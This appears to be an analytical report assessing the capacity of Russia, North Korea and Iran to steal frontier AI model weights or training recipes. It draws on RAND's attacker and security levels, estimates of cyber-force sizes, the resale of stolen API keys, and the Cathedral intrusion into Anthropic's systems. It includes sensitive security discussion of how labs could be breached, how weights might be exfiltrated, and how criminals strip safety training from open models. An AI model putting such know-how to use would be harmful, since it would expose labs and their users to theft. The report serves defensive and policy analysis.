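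Resellers sell AI model access to people who don't want to steal it themselves. One advertised the Chinese model GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% less than the $1.12 its developer charged. A price that low suggests somebody else was paying for the computers, although the reseller may have been passing off a weaker model as GLM.

Demand for the frontier labs' own models is harder to measure. Criminals have largely abandoned chatbots built for crime, such as WormGPT, in favour of mainstream models, and Anthropic's Claude is a "preferred tool" among them, according to ITPro's *AI is now a ‘standard part of the attacker toolkit’*. But Bitsight found that skilled hackers were increasingly discussing open-weight models. Members of Russian- and Chinese-language forums rank models by how readily they comply with requests, and some remove the safety training themselves. Discussion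 of AI on the forums grew by 45% during the study, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. These figures measure discussion rather than sales, and police action had pushed some ransomware gangs into private channels.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published in November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of attacks by hackers using AI agents and reported "a marked rise" since September. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost partly to the same mix of supplies, "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

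The trade in stolen API keys is good evidence that criminals want cheap, anonymous use of AI models, but weak evidence that they want a frontier model's weights. Most of them can do their work with a stolen key or a free downloadable model, and neither requires breaking into a lab. Customers in this trade pay for discounted access to a model that already works and refuses few requests.

Russian intelligence can buy from the same market as criminal hackers. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the attack software that the NCSC sees most often. So an AI company that catches someone in Russia using a stolen key may not be able to tell whether the user is a thief or an intelligence officer.

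## The size and skill of the three states' cyber forces

A state's hackers are hard to count because spies, contractors and criminals overlap. A headcount may cover officers who break into networks, the programmers who support them, private contractors, North Koreans in fake jobs, or gangs that sometimes take orders from the state. Each state relies on a different mix. *Hand and Glove*, a study by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, treats Russia as a "safe haven" for criminals, whereas North Korea has set up bases abroad for its own operators. A North Korean total that includes support staff therefore can't be fairly compared with a Russian total that leaves out the gangs.

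The best-known figure for China is just as rough. RAND writes that the director of the FBI "implied" in 2023 that China has more than 175,000 hackers. He told Congress that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1. That gives at least 175,000 if the FBI had 3,500 cyber staff, but he didn't explain who counted as a Chinese hacker.

### Counting North Korea's hackers

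The best current figure for the size of North Korea's cyber force is 8,400 people. South Korea's Cyber Operations Command gave it to parliament in October 2024, and lawmakers from both main parties passed it on, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024). Unlike most of the alternatives, this figure has a date and a named military source. But the command hasn't publicly explained how it counted, and South Korea's defence ministry had previously used 6,800 for years. Some of the increase may come from a change in method.

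Older estimates of North Korea's cyber forces separate trained hackers from other personnel. UPI (2016) quoted a speaker in Seoul who called 1,700 of the total "mission personnel". Kim (2017), in *Number of N. Korean hackers rises to 7,700*, took a similar breakdown from a South Korean government think tank. Collins (2026), in *The Reconnaissance General Bureau*, credits a third breakdown to an American institute, but his footnote leads to a South Korean news story.

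| Named in | Date of estimate | Trained hackers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | 2016 | 1,700 | 4,200 | 5,900 |
| UPI | July 2016 | 1,700 | 5,100 | 6,800 |
| Kim | March 2017 | 1,700 | 6,000 | 7,700 |

North Korea is unlikely to have added 1,800 support staff in about a year without adding any hackers. More probably, the figure of 1,700 hackers in all three estimates came from the same source, and the estimates differ in which other staff they include. An earlier report from Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, carried by SecurityWeek, put the whole force at 5,900 people, of whom only 1,200 were "professional hackers". So the number who could break into a well-defended company was probably between one and two thousand a decade ago. It may be higher now, but it can't grow quickly. *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026) describes a training system that selects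 gifted children from the age of 11 and takes roughly ten years.

The largest figures are the most weakly sourced. Collins attributes totals of 12,000 and 30,000 to the CIA, but his source is a South Korean book from 2014, not a CIA document. The higher total also includes research centres. NK News' *More than 6,000 hackers are working for North Korea worldwide, report says* cites the US Army's 2020 manual on North Korea for its claim that more than 6,000 hackers may be working abroad. Collins appears to rely on the same manual, which was six years old when he wrote, but gives about 6,000 as the current size of one hacking bureau, at home and abroad.

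IT workers need a separate count. Clifford and colleagues put them "in the thousands", and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found between 1,000 and 1,500 in China. The team also reported a plan to send 40,000 labourers to Russia, including only a few groups of IT workers. Some IT workers steal, but after looking at such thefts, 38 North concluded that the workers don't necessarily have the skills or aims of the hacking units. Adding them to the 8,400 would make the force look larger without much improving the estimate of how many people could get into a lab's protected systems.

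Some of North Korea's hackers steal money rather than spy. The monitoring team thinks the 110 Research Institute, which includes TraderTraitor, probably has more cyber staff than any other part of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, and much of the institute's work is stealing money.

### Research Center 227

North Korea may also have a unit that develops AI for hacking. Daily NK's *N Korea ramps up cyber offensive* reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had ordered the bureau to set up Research Center 227 in Pyongyang. Its tasks were to include defeating security systems, using AI to steal information, and automating the collection and analysis of stolen data. The bureau was looking for about 90 graduates in programming, automation and information security to write tools for hackers abroad and answer their requests around the clock.

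All of this comes from one unnamed source inside North Korea. The monitoring team mentions the centre but cites researchers and media reports, so it doesn't independently confirm that the centre exists. The plan is believable, because the team separately found North Korean hackers using AI chatbots to write phishing messages and malware. If the centre exists at the planned size, its staff equal about 1% of the 8,400. They could still matter more than other groups of that size, because every hacking team can use one good tool. The centre would also be an obvious place in the bureau to use a stolen model or training recipe, though Daily NK's source didn't describe any order to obtain one.

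### How much North Korea spends

RAND reports that North Korea "allegedly" spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. The percentages come from a 2015 BBC article, *North Korean hackers 'could kill', warns key defector*. The defector, Kim Heung-kwang, had taught computer science, but not hacking, at a North Korean university. He left the country in 2004 but said he was still in touch with people who knew the military's cyber operations well.

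The BBC article gives no dollar figure. RAND's range implies a military budget of $4 billion, but outsiders don't know the actual budget. If it were $10 billion, the same percentages would give a range of $1 billion to $2 billion.

The defector also put the force at 6,000 people. Even $400 million spread over that many people is about $67,000 each, more than 40 times North Korea's annual output per person. That looks high, even allowing for the cost of equipment and foreign servers. The estimate also leaves out money that never passes through the budget. The monitoring team says the Andariel group uses ransomware to pay its own running costs, and Clifford and colleagues find that almost all North Korean hacking groups do some work for profit. Because the estimate relies on one man's guess and a second guess to convert it into dollars, it is of little use for judging what North Korea could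 spend on a single operation.

### Russia's units and Iran's contractors

Russia has never published the number of its state hackers, and no foreign government has given a public total comparable to South Korea's estimate for North Korea. In 2017 the Russian security company Zecurion estimated that Russia's cyber forces had about 1,000 people and $300 million a year in funding. That estimate comes from a single company and predates the full-scale war in Ukraine.

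The structure of Russia's cyber forces is better documented than their size. Western governments have identified three GRU units that hack: 26165 (Fancy Bear), 74455 (Sandworm) and 29155, which is better known for sabotage and assassination attempts. The FSB has at least two hacking centres, 16 and 18, and the SVR has its own teams. In 2018 American prosecutors charged twelve officers from units 26165 and 74455 over the hacking of the 2016 US election. According to the prosecutors, some officers wrote malware, others sent phishing emails and others published the stolen files. The indictment is good evidence of how the two units work, but on their size it shows only that they had at least twelve officers between them.

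Russian services also buy from private companies. Documents leaked in 2023 showed that NTC Vulkan, a Moscow software firm, had developed tools for several of the services, including Sandworm's unit. Counting such firms would raise the total, and counting protected criminals would raise it much further.

Iran relies more heavily on contractors. The Revolutionary Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence give work to private companies, some of which are little more than fronts. In 2018 Recorded Future estimated that more than 50 organisations were competing for these contracts. Its main source, a former Iranian hacker, said that officials sometimes split a job between contractors because they didn't fully trust any of them.

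Staff counts for these companies are rare, but in 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned 45 people who had worked for one such company, Rana Intelligence Computing, a front for the Ministry of Intelligence. If all 50 organisations were that size, Iran would have about 2,250 contractors, but nobody has shown that Rana was typical. Contractors also change company names after sanctions, so the same people can be counted twice. Iranian commanders have claimed far larger numbers of cyber volunteers in the Basij militia, but many of those volunteers post propaganda and couldn't break into a network.

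### What skilled hackers can do

A large force can send more phishing emails and attack more companies at once. But getting into a well-defended lab and staying there depends more on the skill of a few people. Signs of that skill include exploiting software flaws that the maker doesn't know about, staying hidden for months, reaching a target through its suppliers and placing people inside the target.

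Russia has the strongest record of the three in exploiting unknown software flaws and staying undetected. Fancy Bear, a Russian military intelligence group, exploited an unknown flaw in Microsoft's Outlook email program for almost a year before Microsoft fixed it in March 2023. The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the software company SolarWinds in September 2019, and nobody exposed its tampering with the company's updates until December 2020.

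The clearest demonstration of Russian skill is an operation by the FSB's Turla group against Iranian hackers, which British and American intelligence agencies reported in October 2019. Turla broke into the hackers' systems, took their tools, used their servers and entered networks the Iranians had already compromised. British officials said the operation had reached organisations in at least 20 countries. The Iranians almost certainly didn't know, and victims who found traces would have had reason to blame Iran. Turla had to understand another intelligence service's methods well enough to take them over, but it didn't need a large staff.

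North Korea has become very good at attacking targets through their suppliers. In 2022 an employee of 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses, installed on a personal computer a trading program that North Korean hackers had tampered with. The hackers used it to get into 3CX and tamper with the company's own software, which 3CX said had 600,000 business customers. The security company Mandiant had never before seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another. As in the SolarWinds case, the hackers seem to have pursued only a few of the customers they could reach, including cryptocurrency companies. But customers' security software flagged the tampered 3CX software within weeks, whereas the SolarWinds updates had gone unnoticed for about nine months.

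North Korea has also improved at exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Google's analysts linked five of those exploited in 2024 to North Korean hackers and five to Chinese state groups. The monitoring team judges that the North Korean programme is "approaching" those of China and Russia in sophistication. No other state is known to place as many people inside foreign companies, although this takes deception more than technical skill.

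Iran's hackers usually rely on software flaws that others have just published or on deceiving people, sometimes very patiently. In 2021 the security company Proofpoint reported that Iranian hackers had invented "Marcella Flores", an aerobics instructor in Liverpool, and used her social media profile to befriend an employee of an American defence contractor's subsidiary. They exchanged messages, photographs and a video with the employee over many months before sending malware. Facebook traced some of the group's malware to a Tehran company with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, so contractors probably ran the operation. A lab with excellent software security could still lose a training recipe this way.

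A state can also buy skill. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker that openly counts the Russian government among its customers. Russia may therefore have tools that its own hackers couldn't have built, and we couldn't learn of them by counting its hackers.

### Rankings of cyber power

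In 2021, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) assessed the cyber capabilities of 15 countries under seven headings, including strategy, intelligence, the digital economy, security and offensive capability. It put the United States alone in the top tier, Russia and China in the second, and Iran and North Korea in the third, along with Indonesia and Malaysia. This method counts a weak digital economy against a country, even if its hackers are good.

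In 2022 Harvard's Belfer Center ranked 30 countries by cyber power and put Russia third, Iran tenth and North Korea fourteenth. It scored each country's capability and intent for eight goals, such as foreign espionage, destroying infrastructure and making money, then multiplied the two scores for each goal and averaged the results. A country that scores 0.9 for capability and 0.2 for intent on a goal therefore gets 0.18, while a much less capable country that scores 0.5 and 0.8 gets 0.40.

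This helps to explain why the two rankings disagree about Iran. Belfer ranked Iran above Canada and Israel, while IISS had placed both a tier above Iran. Belfer also relied on public evidence, which favours countries whose operations become known. Neither ranking measures how likely a state is to succeed against a single company, and both predate North Korea's largest thefts and most of the war in Ukraine. IISS studied ten more countries in 2023, but not Russia, Iran or North Korea.

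Collins quotes an older, less fully explained ranking from an organisation called Technolytics, which scored China 4.2 out of five, Russia 4.0, Iran 3.4 and North Korea 2.8. He took the scores from a 2016 news story, and they deserve no weight today.

Newer comparisons cover only part of the subject. The World Cybercrime Index, published in 2024 by an Oxford-led team, ranks Russia first and North Korea seventh, but it measures crime for profit and is based on a 2021 survey of experts. Trend Micro's *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025* compares China, North Korea and Russia but omits Iran.

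Other companies count attacks instead of people. *State-sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5%* (Park, 2026) reports that the South Korean security company S2W recorded 147 state-backed operations in the second half of 2025 and 7.5% more, or about 158, in the first half of 2026. Herald Economy's *북한, 한국 노린 해킹 늘었다…AI·딥페이크까지 악용* (2026) attributes 99 attacks to North Korea, apparently from the same count. That would be 63% of the 2026 total, but a company in Seoul can detect North Korean attacks more easily than Russian ones. The count also understates the activity of stealthier attackers, because it includes only intrusions that someone has detected.

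## Where the three states fall on attacker scales for model theft

RAND grades single operations because the total number of hackers a state employs is a poor guide to how many it would assign to one AI lab. RAND's five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, describe the people, time, money and prior access behind an attempt to steal a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same definitions for the theft of recipes.

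| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to the lab |
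| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND does not assign a level to any country, and one country can run operations at several levels. For example, one Russian military intelligence team can send phishing emails at OC2 while another spends a year on an OC4 operation. The levels' titles are only examples, and their descriptions take precedence.

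The numbers are upper limits. OC4's budget is ten times OC3's, but OC5's is a hundred times OC4's. An operation with 300 people and $50 million is too big for OC4 but uses only a twentieth of OC5's budget. A state whose best operations fall between OC4 and OC5 in this way is hard to place.

RAND's matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe defences. A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation, and one at SL4 can probably stop most OC4 operations. RAND says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. A lab needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5 it would also keep its weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

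### How experts scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 people, including six national security specialists from government and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It asked experts to score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each of 38 ways to obtain model weights was for each level of attacker. The experts could then comment on draft scores and debate them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each final score is RAND's judgment of where opinion centred rather than a calculated average.

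The imagined victim was an average technology company with security at SL1. A high score means an attack would probably work against such a company, which may have spent far less on security than a frontier lab. Each score also describes a single operation. If one operation has a 10% chance of success, ten independent ones have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). An attacker can make up for a lower level on the scale by trying repeatedly, as the 57 failed attempts on Binance suggest.

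RAND's scores partly reflect willingness as well as capacity, because they account for whether the attacker would accept an attack's cost and risk. A state that doesn't much fear exposure might attempt attacks that a more cautious state at the same level would avoid.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is therefore least reliable at the levels that matter most for states. RAND also found that eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only at OC4 or OC5, so a lab that expects OC4 attackers needs defences it could otherwise do without.

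A state's level matters less for recipes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked their 20 specialists for yes-or-no ratings and converted the totals to the same five-point scale. The specialists rated human intelligence as highly feasible at every level, including OC1.

### North Korea

Placing the three states on this scale requires inference from their known staff, money and past operations. North Korea has enough people and money for an OC4 operation. The hundred people needed are little more than 1% of its estimated 8,400 cyber staff, and the $10 million budget is at most 2.5% of the $400 million to $800 million that RAND cites for its yearly cyber spending. That spending estimate is weak, but OC4 would be affordable even if the estimate were far off. North Korea's IT workers also give it an unusual way into foreign companies. Its main gap at this level is in intercepting communications,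 because very little foreign internet traffic passes through the country.

North Korea could not run many OC4 operations at once. RAND writes that the top cyber nations can carry out more than 100 a year. At full size, 100 operations would take 10,000 people and $1 billion a year, which is more people than North Korea has in its whole cyber force and more money than it is estimated to spend. If each operation needed 100 trained hackers, the 1,700 that South Korean sources counted a decade ago could run only 17, and none would be left to steal cryptocurrency.

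An OC5 operation would take up a large share of North Korea's cited budget and trained hackers. Spread over three years, $1 billion is about $333 million a year, or 42% to 83% of that budget. Over five years, it is $200 million a year, or 25% to 50%. The cost could be lower, since $1 billion is the upper limit and a state can reuse tools it has already built. But the operation's 1,000 people would be more than half of those 1,700 trained hackers, and the state would lose much of what the hackers earn.

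The Binance theft largely solves North Korea's money problem. If money launderers took half of the roughly $3.4 billion still beyond the authorities' reach in late November, North Korea would keep $1.7 billion, enough for the entire OC5 budget with $700 million left over. The weapons programmes probably have first claim on the money, but Pyongyang could now pay for such an operation if it wanted to, which seemed unlikely under the older budget estimate.

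A state can't quickly buy expertise that is years ahead of the public state of the art. North Korea takes about ten years to train a hacker, so children it selected with new money this year would be ready in the mid-2030s. It could buy undisclosed software flaws from brokers, but each flaw is useful only until somebody fixes it, and North Korea still wouldn't employ the people who can find more. Few of the world's best specialists would move to Pyongyang, and sanctions make it illegal for many of them to work for North Korea from home.

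RAND describes states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before others discovered them. No comparable example from North Korea is public. Even the Binance theft relied on familiar methods, and a team of about ten could plausibly have done it, although nobody outside the operation knows how many took part. The lack of an example is a reason to doubt that North Korea can reach OC5, but it isn't proof, because states hide their best methods.

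### Russia and Iran

Russia can almost certainly carry out OC4 operations. Its services employ hackers, officers who recruit agents, and saboteurs who work abroad, the mix of professions that RAND describes. They can also intercept communications inside Russia.

The SolarWinds operation, which lasted more than a year, may have come close to OC5. In 2021 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told US senators that at least 1,000 engineers had probably worked on it, which is the number in RAND's definition of OC5. But he did not explain how Microsoft arrived at the figure, and as one of the victims, Microsoft had a reason to describe the attackers as exceptional. The FSB's takeover of Iranian hackers' systems is better evidence of rare skill.

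Russia could also afford an OC5 operation, since it spends well over $100 billion a year on defence. It is much less certain that Russia would choose an AI lab as the target, because even the most capable states run only a handful of these operations, and many of Russia's best hackers are working against Ukraine and the governments that support it. Russia could probably exceed OC4 against a lab and might reach OC5, but it would have to take skilled people away from the war.

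Iran's usual operations, which rely on deception and published software flaws, look more like OC3 or below. Iran could find 100 people and $10 million for a target it cared about. It would have more trouble getting those people to work together for a year, because it gives much of the work to competing contractors. Iran's control of its own phone and internet networks helps it spy on Iranians but is little use against a lab in California.

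An Iranian operation that relies on patient deception, like the one that used a fake aerobics instructor, might reach the lower end of OC4. There is no public sign that Iran could mount an OC5 operation.

| State | Usual operations (inferred) | Best operations (inferred) | Main obstacle to going higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | OC3 to OC4 | Above OC4, possibly OC5 | The war occupies its best people |
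| North Korea | OC3 to OC4 | OC4 | Too few people with advanced expertise |
| Iran | OC2 to OC3 | Lower end of OC4 | Technical skill and coordination |

### The forecast published with AI 2027

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) adapts RAND's levels for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up sharply and China steals an American company's best model in early 2027. It counts a company as secure at a given level only if the company has a 95% chance of preventing an attacker of that level from stealing the weights in under two months. RAND's definitions don't include a probability or a time limit.

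The deadline matters because a large file takes time to copy unnoticed. Dean expected frontier models to take up about eight terabytes by December 2026. Copying that much in two months takes an average speed of about 12 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. If the lab limited the thief to one megabit per second, copying would take two years. Restricting outgoing traffic could therefore delay even a very skilled attacker, unless somebody carried the data out on a disk.

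Dean also changes the meaning of one of RAND's figures. RAND writes that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but Dean summarizes this as attackers running more than 100 a year worldwide. That would make operations of this size look much rarer than RAND thinks they are.

Dean's forecast of weight theft covers only theft by China, but its estimate of the labs' defences is also relevant to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Dean put leading American start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights in late 2024, partly because Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees could work with the weights, and expected the leading company to reach level 3 by December 2026. If Dean is right, an OC4 operation would be enough to steal a model, and Russia's extra capacity would make little difference. That capacity would matter much more against a lab at SL4, whose defences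 should stop most of what North Korea and Iran could attempt.

Dean thinks recipes were even less secure, and suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, which any of the three states could pay, might have been enough to steal something important.

Dean also cites a poll from an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. The question didn't name a state, and people who attend such workshops are probably more worried about theft than most.

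### Insiders with small budgets

A fake employee is hard to place on a scale based largely on staff and money. A North Korean IT worker costs the state little and earns it a salary, so by budget alone he might belong in OC1. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a professional gang, not because they have the same skills. RAND has in mind people with significant access, such as a senior researcher (an example Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat), but most remote programmers have much less.

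RAND designed SL2 to stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, but not attacks by insiders. A lab at SL2 could therefore keep out a skilled criminal and still lose its weights to one well-placed employee. If a planted worker gave his password to a hundred colleagues in Pyongyang, the lab would face an OC4 operation that already had someone inside.

Access can matter more than money, even for attackers with no apparent state backing. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had used its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* cites Bloomberg's account that the users belonged to a private online forum and got in through a system for Anthropic's suppliers. One of them reportedly had access through a job at a contractor. Their budget was probably near the bottom of RAND's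 scale, though they gained only use of the model, not a copy of its weights.

### Cheaper skilled work from AI agents

When RAND published its scores in 2024, it warned that some attacks might become much more or less feasible. AI agents have since become much better at hacking. Anthropic thinks that attackers can now use them to do "the work of entire teams of experienced hackers" (Smith, 2025), and that this could let groups with less experience and money carry out large attacks.

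If AI agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, as Anthropic estimated they did in the Chinese campaign of 2025, ten people could do the tactical work of 50 to 100. An OC3 team could then do almost as much hacking as an OC4 team, though its members would have to check the agents' results. It would still lack an OC4 operation's legal cover, intercepted communications and recruited spies.

AI agents also let attackers do more with small budgets. OC1's $1,000 pays for 11 of AISI's long hacking attempts with Claude, so an amateur can buy attempts at tasks that would take an expert about 220 hours in total. Many would fail, especially against an alert defender. Even so, a small team in 2026 can try much more than a team with the same staff and budget could when RAND set its levels.

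Iran may gain the most from AI agents, because it is the least technically skilled of the three and its contractors can download capable models for free. Agents could also help North Korea run more OC4 operations at once. They help Russia less at the top of the scale, since every other attacker can get the same help from a publicly available model.

Advanced models may even shrink the lead of the most skilled states. Anthropic says Mythos can find decades-old security flaws, according to Daily Sabah. A defender with such a model may find and fix a flaw that Russian intelligence has been saving for an important operation.

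### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

The best recent test of what AI agents can do against a frontier lab comes from Cathedral, an American start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency. In October 2026 Cathedral claimed that its agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), the agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace messages on Slack. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the whole effort took longer than 12 hours.

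Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the researchers had not reached the model weights, the code for its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting.

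The companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. 凤凰网 reports that he considered the problems significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

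The break-in fits OC2 or OC3 better than OC1. The time it took would fit OC1, but Cathedral's staff are professionals and presumably used tools they had already built. All three states can mount operations at OC2 and OC3.

RAND counts an attack as successful only if it directly helps the thief steal the weights. Cathedral's entry may not meet that test, because nobody has shown that the sales and personnel systems offered a route to the weights. Recipes are easier to reach this way, because some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models and a useful training method can be short enough to fit in one message. The case is therefore better evidence that a low-budget operation could steal a recipe than that it could steal a model.

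To steal the weights, a state team would have to get from the business software to the machines that hold them, copy several terabytes and avoid the monitoring that caught some of Cathedral's activity. This might take months inside the company, and OC4's larger staff and longer timetable would help far more with this work than with getting in.

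## How Western intelligence services rank the three states

Placing Russia, North Korea and Iran on RAND's scale means inferring their abilities from public evidence. Intelligence services can also draw on intercepted messages, informants and confidential reports from victims, and several governments regularly publish comparisons of foreign hackers. Nearly all of these concern threats to a whole country, so a state that ranks high may still pose little danger to an AI lab.

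### How the assessments are made

The best-known comparison is the Annual Threat Assessment, which American intelligence agencies must by law produce each year. The 18 members of the U.S. Intelligence Community combine secret intelligence with open sources and information from private companies. The 2026 edition, released on 18 March, uses information available by 14 March. It covers the most direct threats to the United States, mainly over the following year, so it may leave out a danger to a single company or one that builds slowly.

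A 2015 American intelligence directive defines "probably" and "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance, "very likely" as 80% to 95%, and "almost certainly" as 95% to 99%. British analysts use a similar scale. The 2026 assessment uses these words without defining them, so an ordinary reader may take "probably" to mean close to certain.

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that North Korea's cryptocurrency haul in 2025 was "probably" $2 billion (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). On the directive's scale, "probably" leaves a 20% to 45% chance that the estimate is wrong.

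An argument also becomes less likely to hold when it depends on more than one uncertain claim. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a state wants a certain model, and a 70% chance that it could steal the model if it tried. Each claim is "probable", but the chance that both are true is 49%. The directive treats confidence separately from likelihood, and the cyber pages of the 2026 assessment give no confidence levels.

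The agencies leave out details that could expose their sources, and offer policymakers more in classified briefings. Politics can also affect what a government will put in writing. In 2025 British prosecutors dropped a case against two men accused of spying for China. The prosecutors said the government would not provide evidence that China had been a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences, between 2021 and 2023. Yet the government's cyber security agency, the NCSC, had written of "advanced threats" from China in its 2023 review, as Great Yorkshire Radio pointed out.

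### The cyber pages of March 2026

The U.S. Intelligence Community expects hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with ransomware groups, to remain "critical threats" to American networks. It judges that they will "almost certainly" continue their attacks, a safe prediction because these countries have hacked American targets for years. The comparisons between states are more useful, but most don't include a probability.

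In their written assessment, the agencies call China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to the American government, companies and infrastructure. They call Russia a "persistent, advanced" threat, both for spying and for destructive attacks. They say both countries are improving "premier" attack capabilities and pre-positioning, which means gaining access in advance to systems they might want to disrupt in a conflict. The written assessment therefore places Russia second, but Gabbard's spoken summary put the two countries level, as "the most persistent and active threats". Neither version explains the difference.

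The agencies rate Iran lower. They write that its cyberattacks have worked against "poorly defended targets and weaker opponents", and cite Albania, where Iranian hackers disrupted government services in 2022. During the 12-Day War of 2025, Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks and to launch its own in response. The agencies still believe that Iran persistently intends to attack the United States and its allies. They write that attacks by Iran's sympathisers abroad will "probably" be less technically advanced.

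North Korea's programme is "sophisticated and agile", and its use of insiders also threatens targets with stronger defences. For an AI lab, the contrast with Iran may be the most useful part of these pages, because it concerns how well the target is defended. But the agencies name no well-defended company that a North Korean insider has stolen from, and getting hired by a lab is much easier than getting access to its weights.

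### No mention of theft from AI labs

In its pages on AI, the assessment names only one rival to the United States, China, which it calls "the most capable competitor." It says that China aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. Those pages do not mention Russia, Iran or North Korea.

The 34-page assessment contains nothing about the theft of AI models, training methods or intellectual property in general. The only thefts it covers are of money, of data by ransomware groups, and of files that an Iran-linked group claimed to have copied during its wiping attack in March 2026.

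American models were nevertheless being copied, according to Anthropic and the US government. In February, a month before the assessment, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In April a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of copying on an "industrial scale", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the American cyber defence agency CISA issued a formal warning about distillation, which named six Chinese companies and dated the activity to 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

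So the March assessment left out copying by companies from the country at the top of its cyber ranking, though officials later traced that copying back two years. Its silence about Russia, Iran and North Korea is therefore very weak evidence that they are not targeting AI labs. The September warning is only slightly stronger evidence. It was specifically about AI companies, but its title, listed in NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026), limits it to companies based in China, so there was no reason to name anyone else in it.

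### Changes since 2024

The U.S. Intelligence Community called China the most active and persistent cyber threat in 2024 and used almost the same words in 2025 and 2026. Its descriptions of Russia, Iran and North Korea have changed more.

In 2024 the US intelligence agencies called Russia an "enduring global cyber threat", even though it was prioritizing the war in Ukraine. The *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, credited Russia with "repeated success compromising sensitive targets for intelligence collection". Tulsi Gabbard, the office's director, cited the 2023 break-in at Microsoft as an example in her testimony that year.

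The agencies called Iran a "major threat" to American networks in both 2024 and 2025, citing its growing expertise and willingness to act aggressively. The word "major" does not appear in the 2026 cyber pages. In 2024 the agencies also stressed Iran's willingness to attack countries with stronger cyber capabilities than its own. That is compatible with the 2026 judgment that Iran has succeeded mainly against weak opponents, since willingness to attack does not imply success.

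The agencies called North Korea's programme "sophisticated and agile" in 2024 and again in 2026. The 2025 edition omitted the phrase and concentrated on stolen cryptocurrency. The official estimate of North Korea's takings rose from "hundreds of millions of dollars per year" to at least $1 billion. In 2025 the agencies also warned that North Korea might spy on companies working on aerospace, submarines or hypersonic weapons, but they did not mention AI companies.

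Two statements from 2025 that are relevant to AI labs have no equivalent in 2026. The first is that China had taken "hundreds of gigabytes" of intellectual property from firms on three continents. A one-terabyte model would be larger than all of that. The second is that China was more cautious than Russia, Iran and North Korea about damaging its image by being too aggressive. If that is still true, any of the three might accept a risk of exposure that would deter China.

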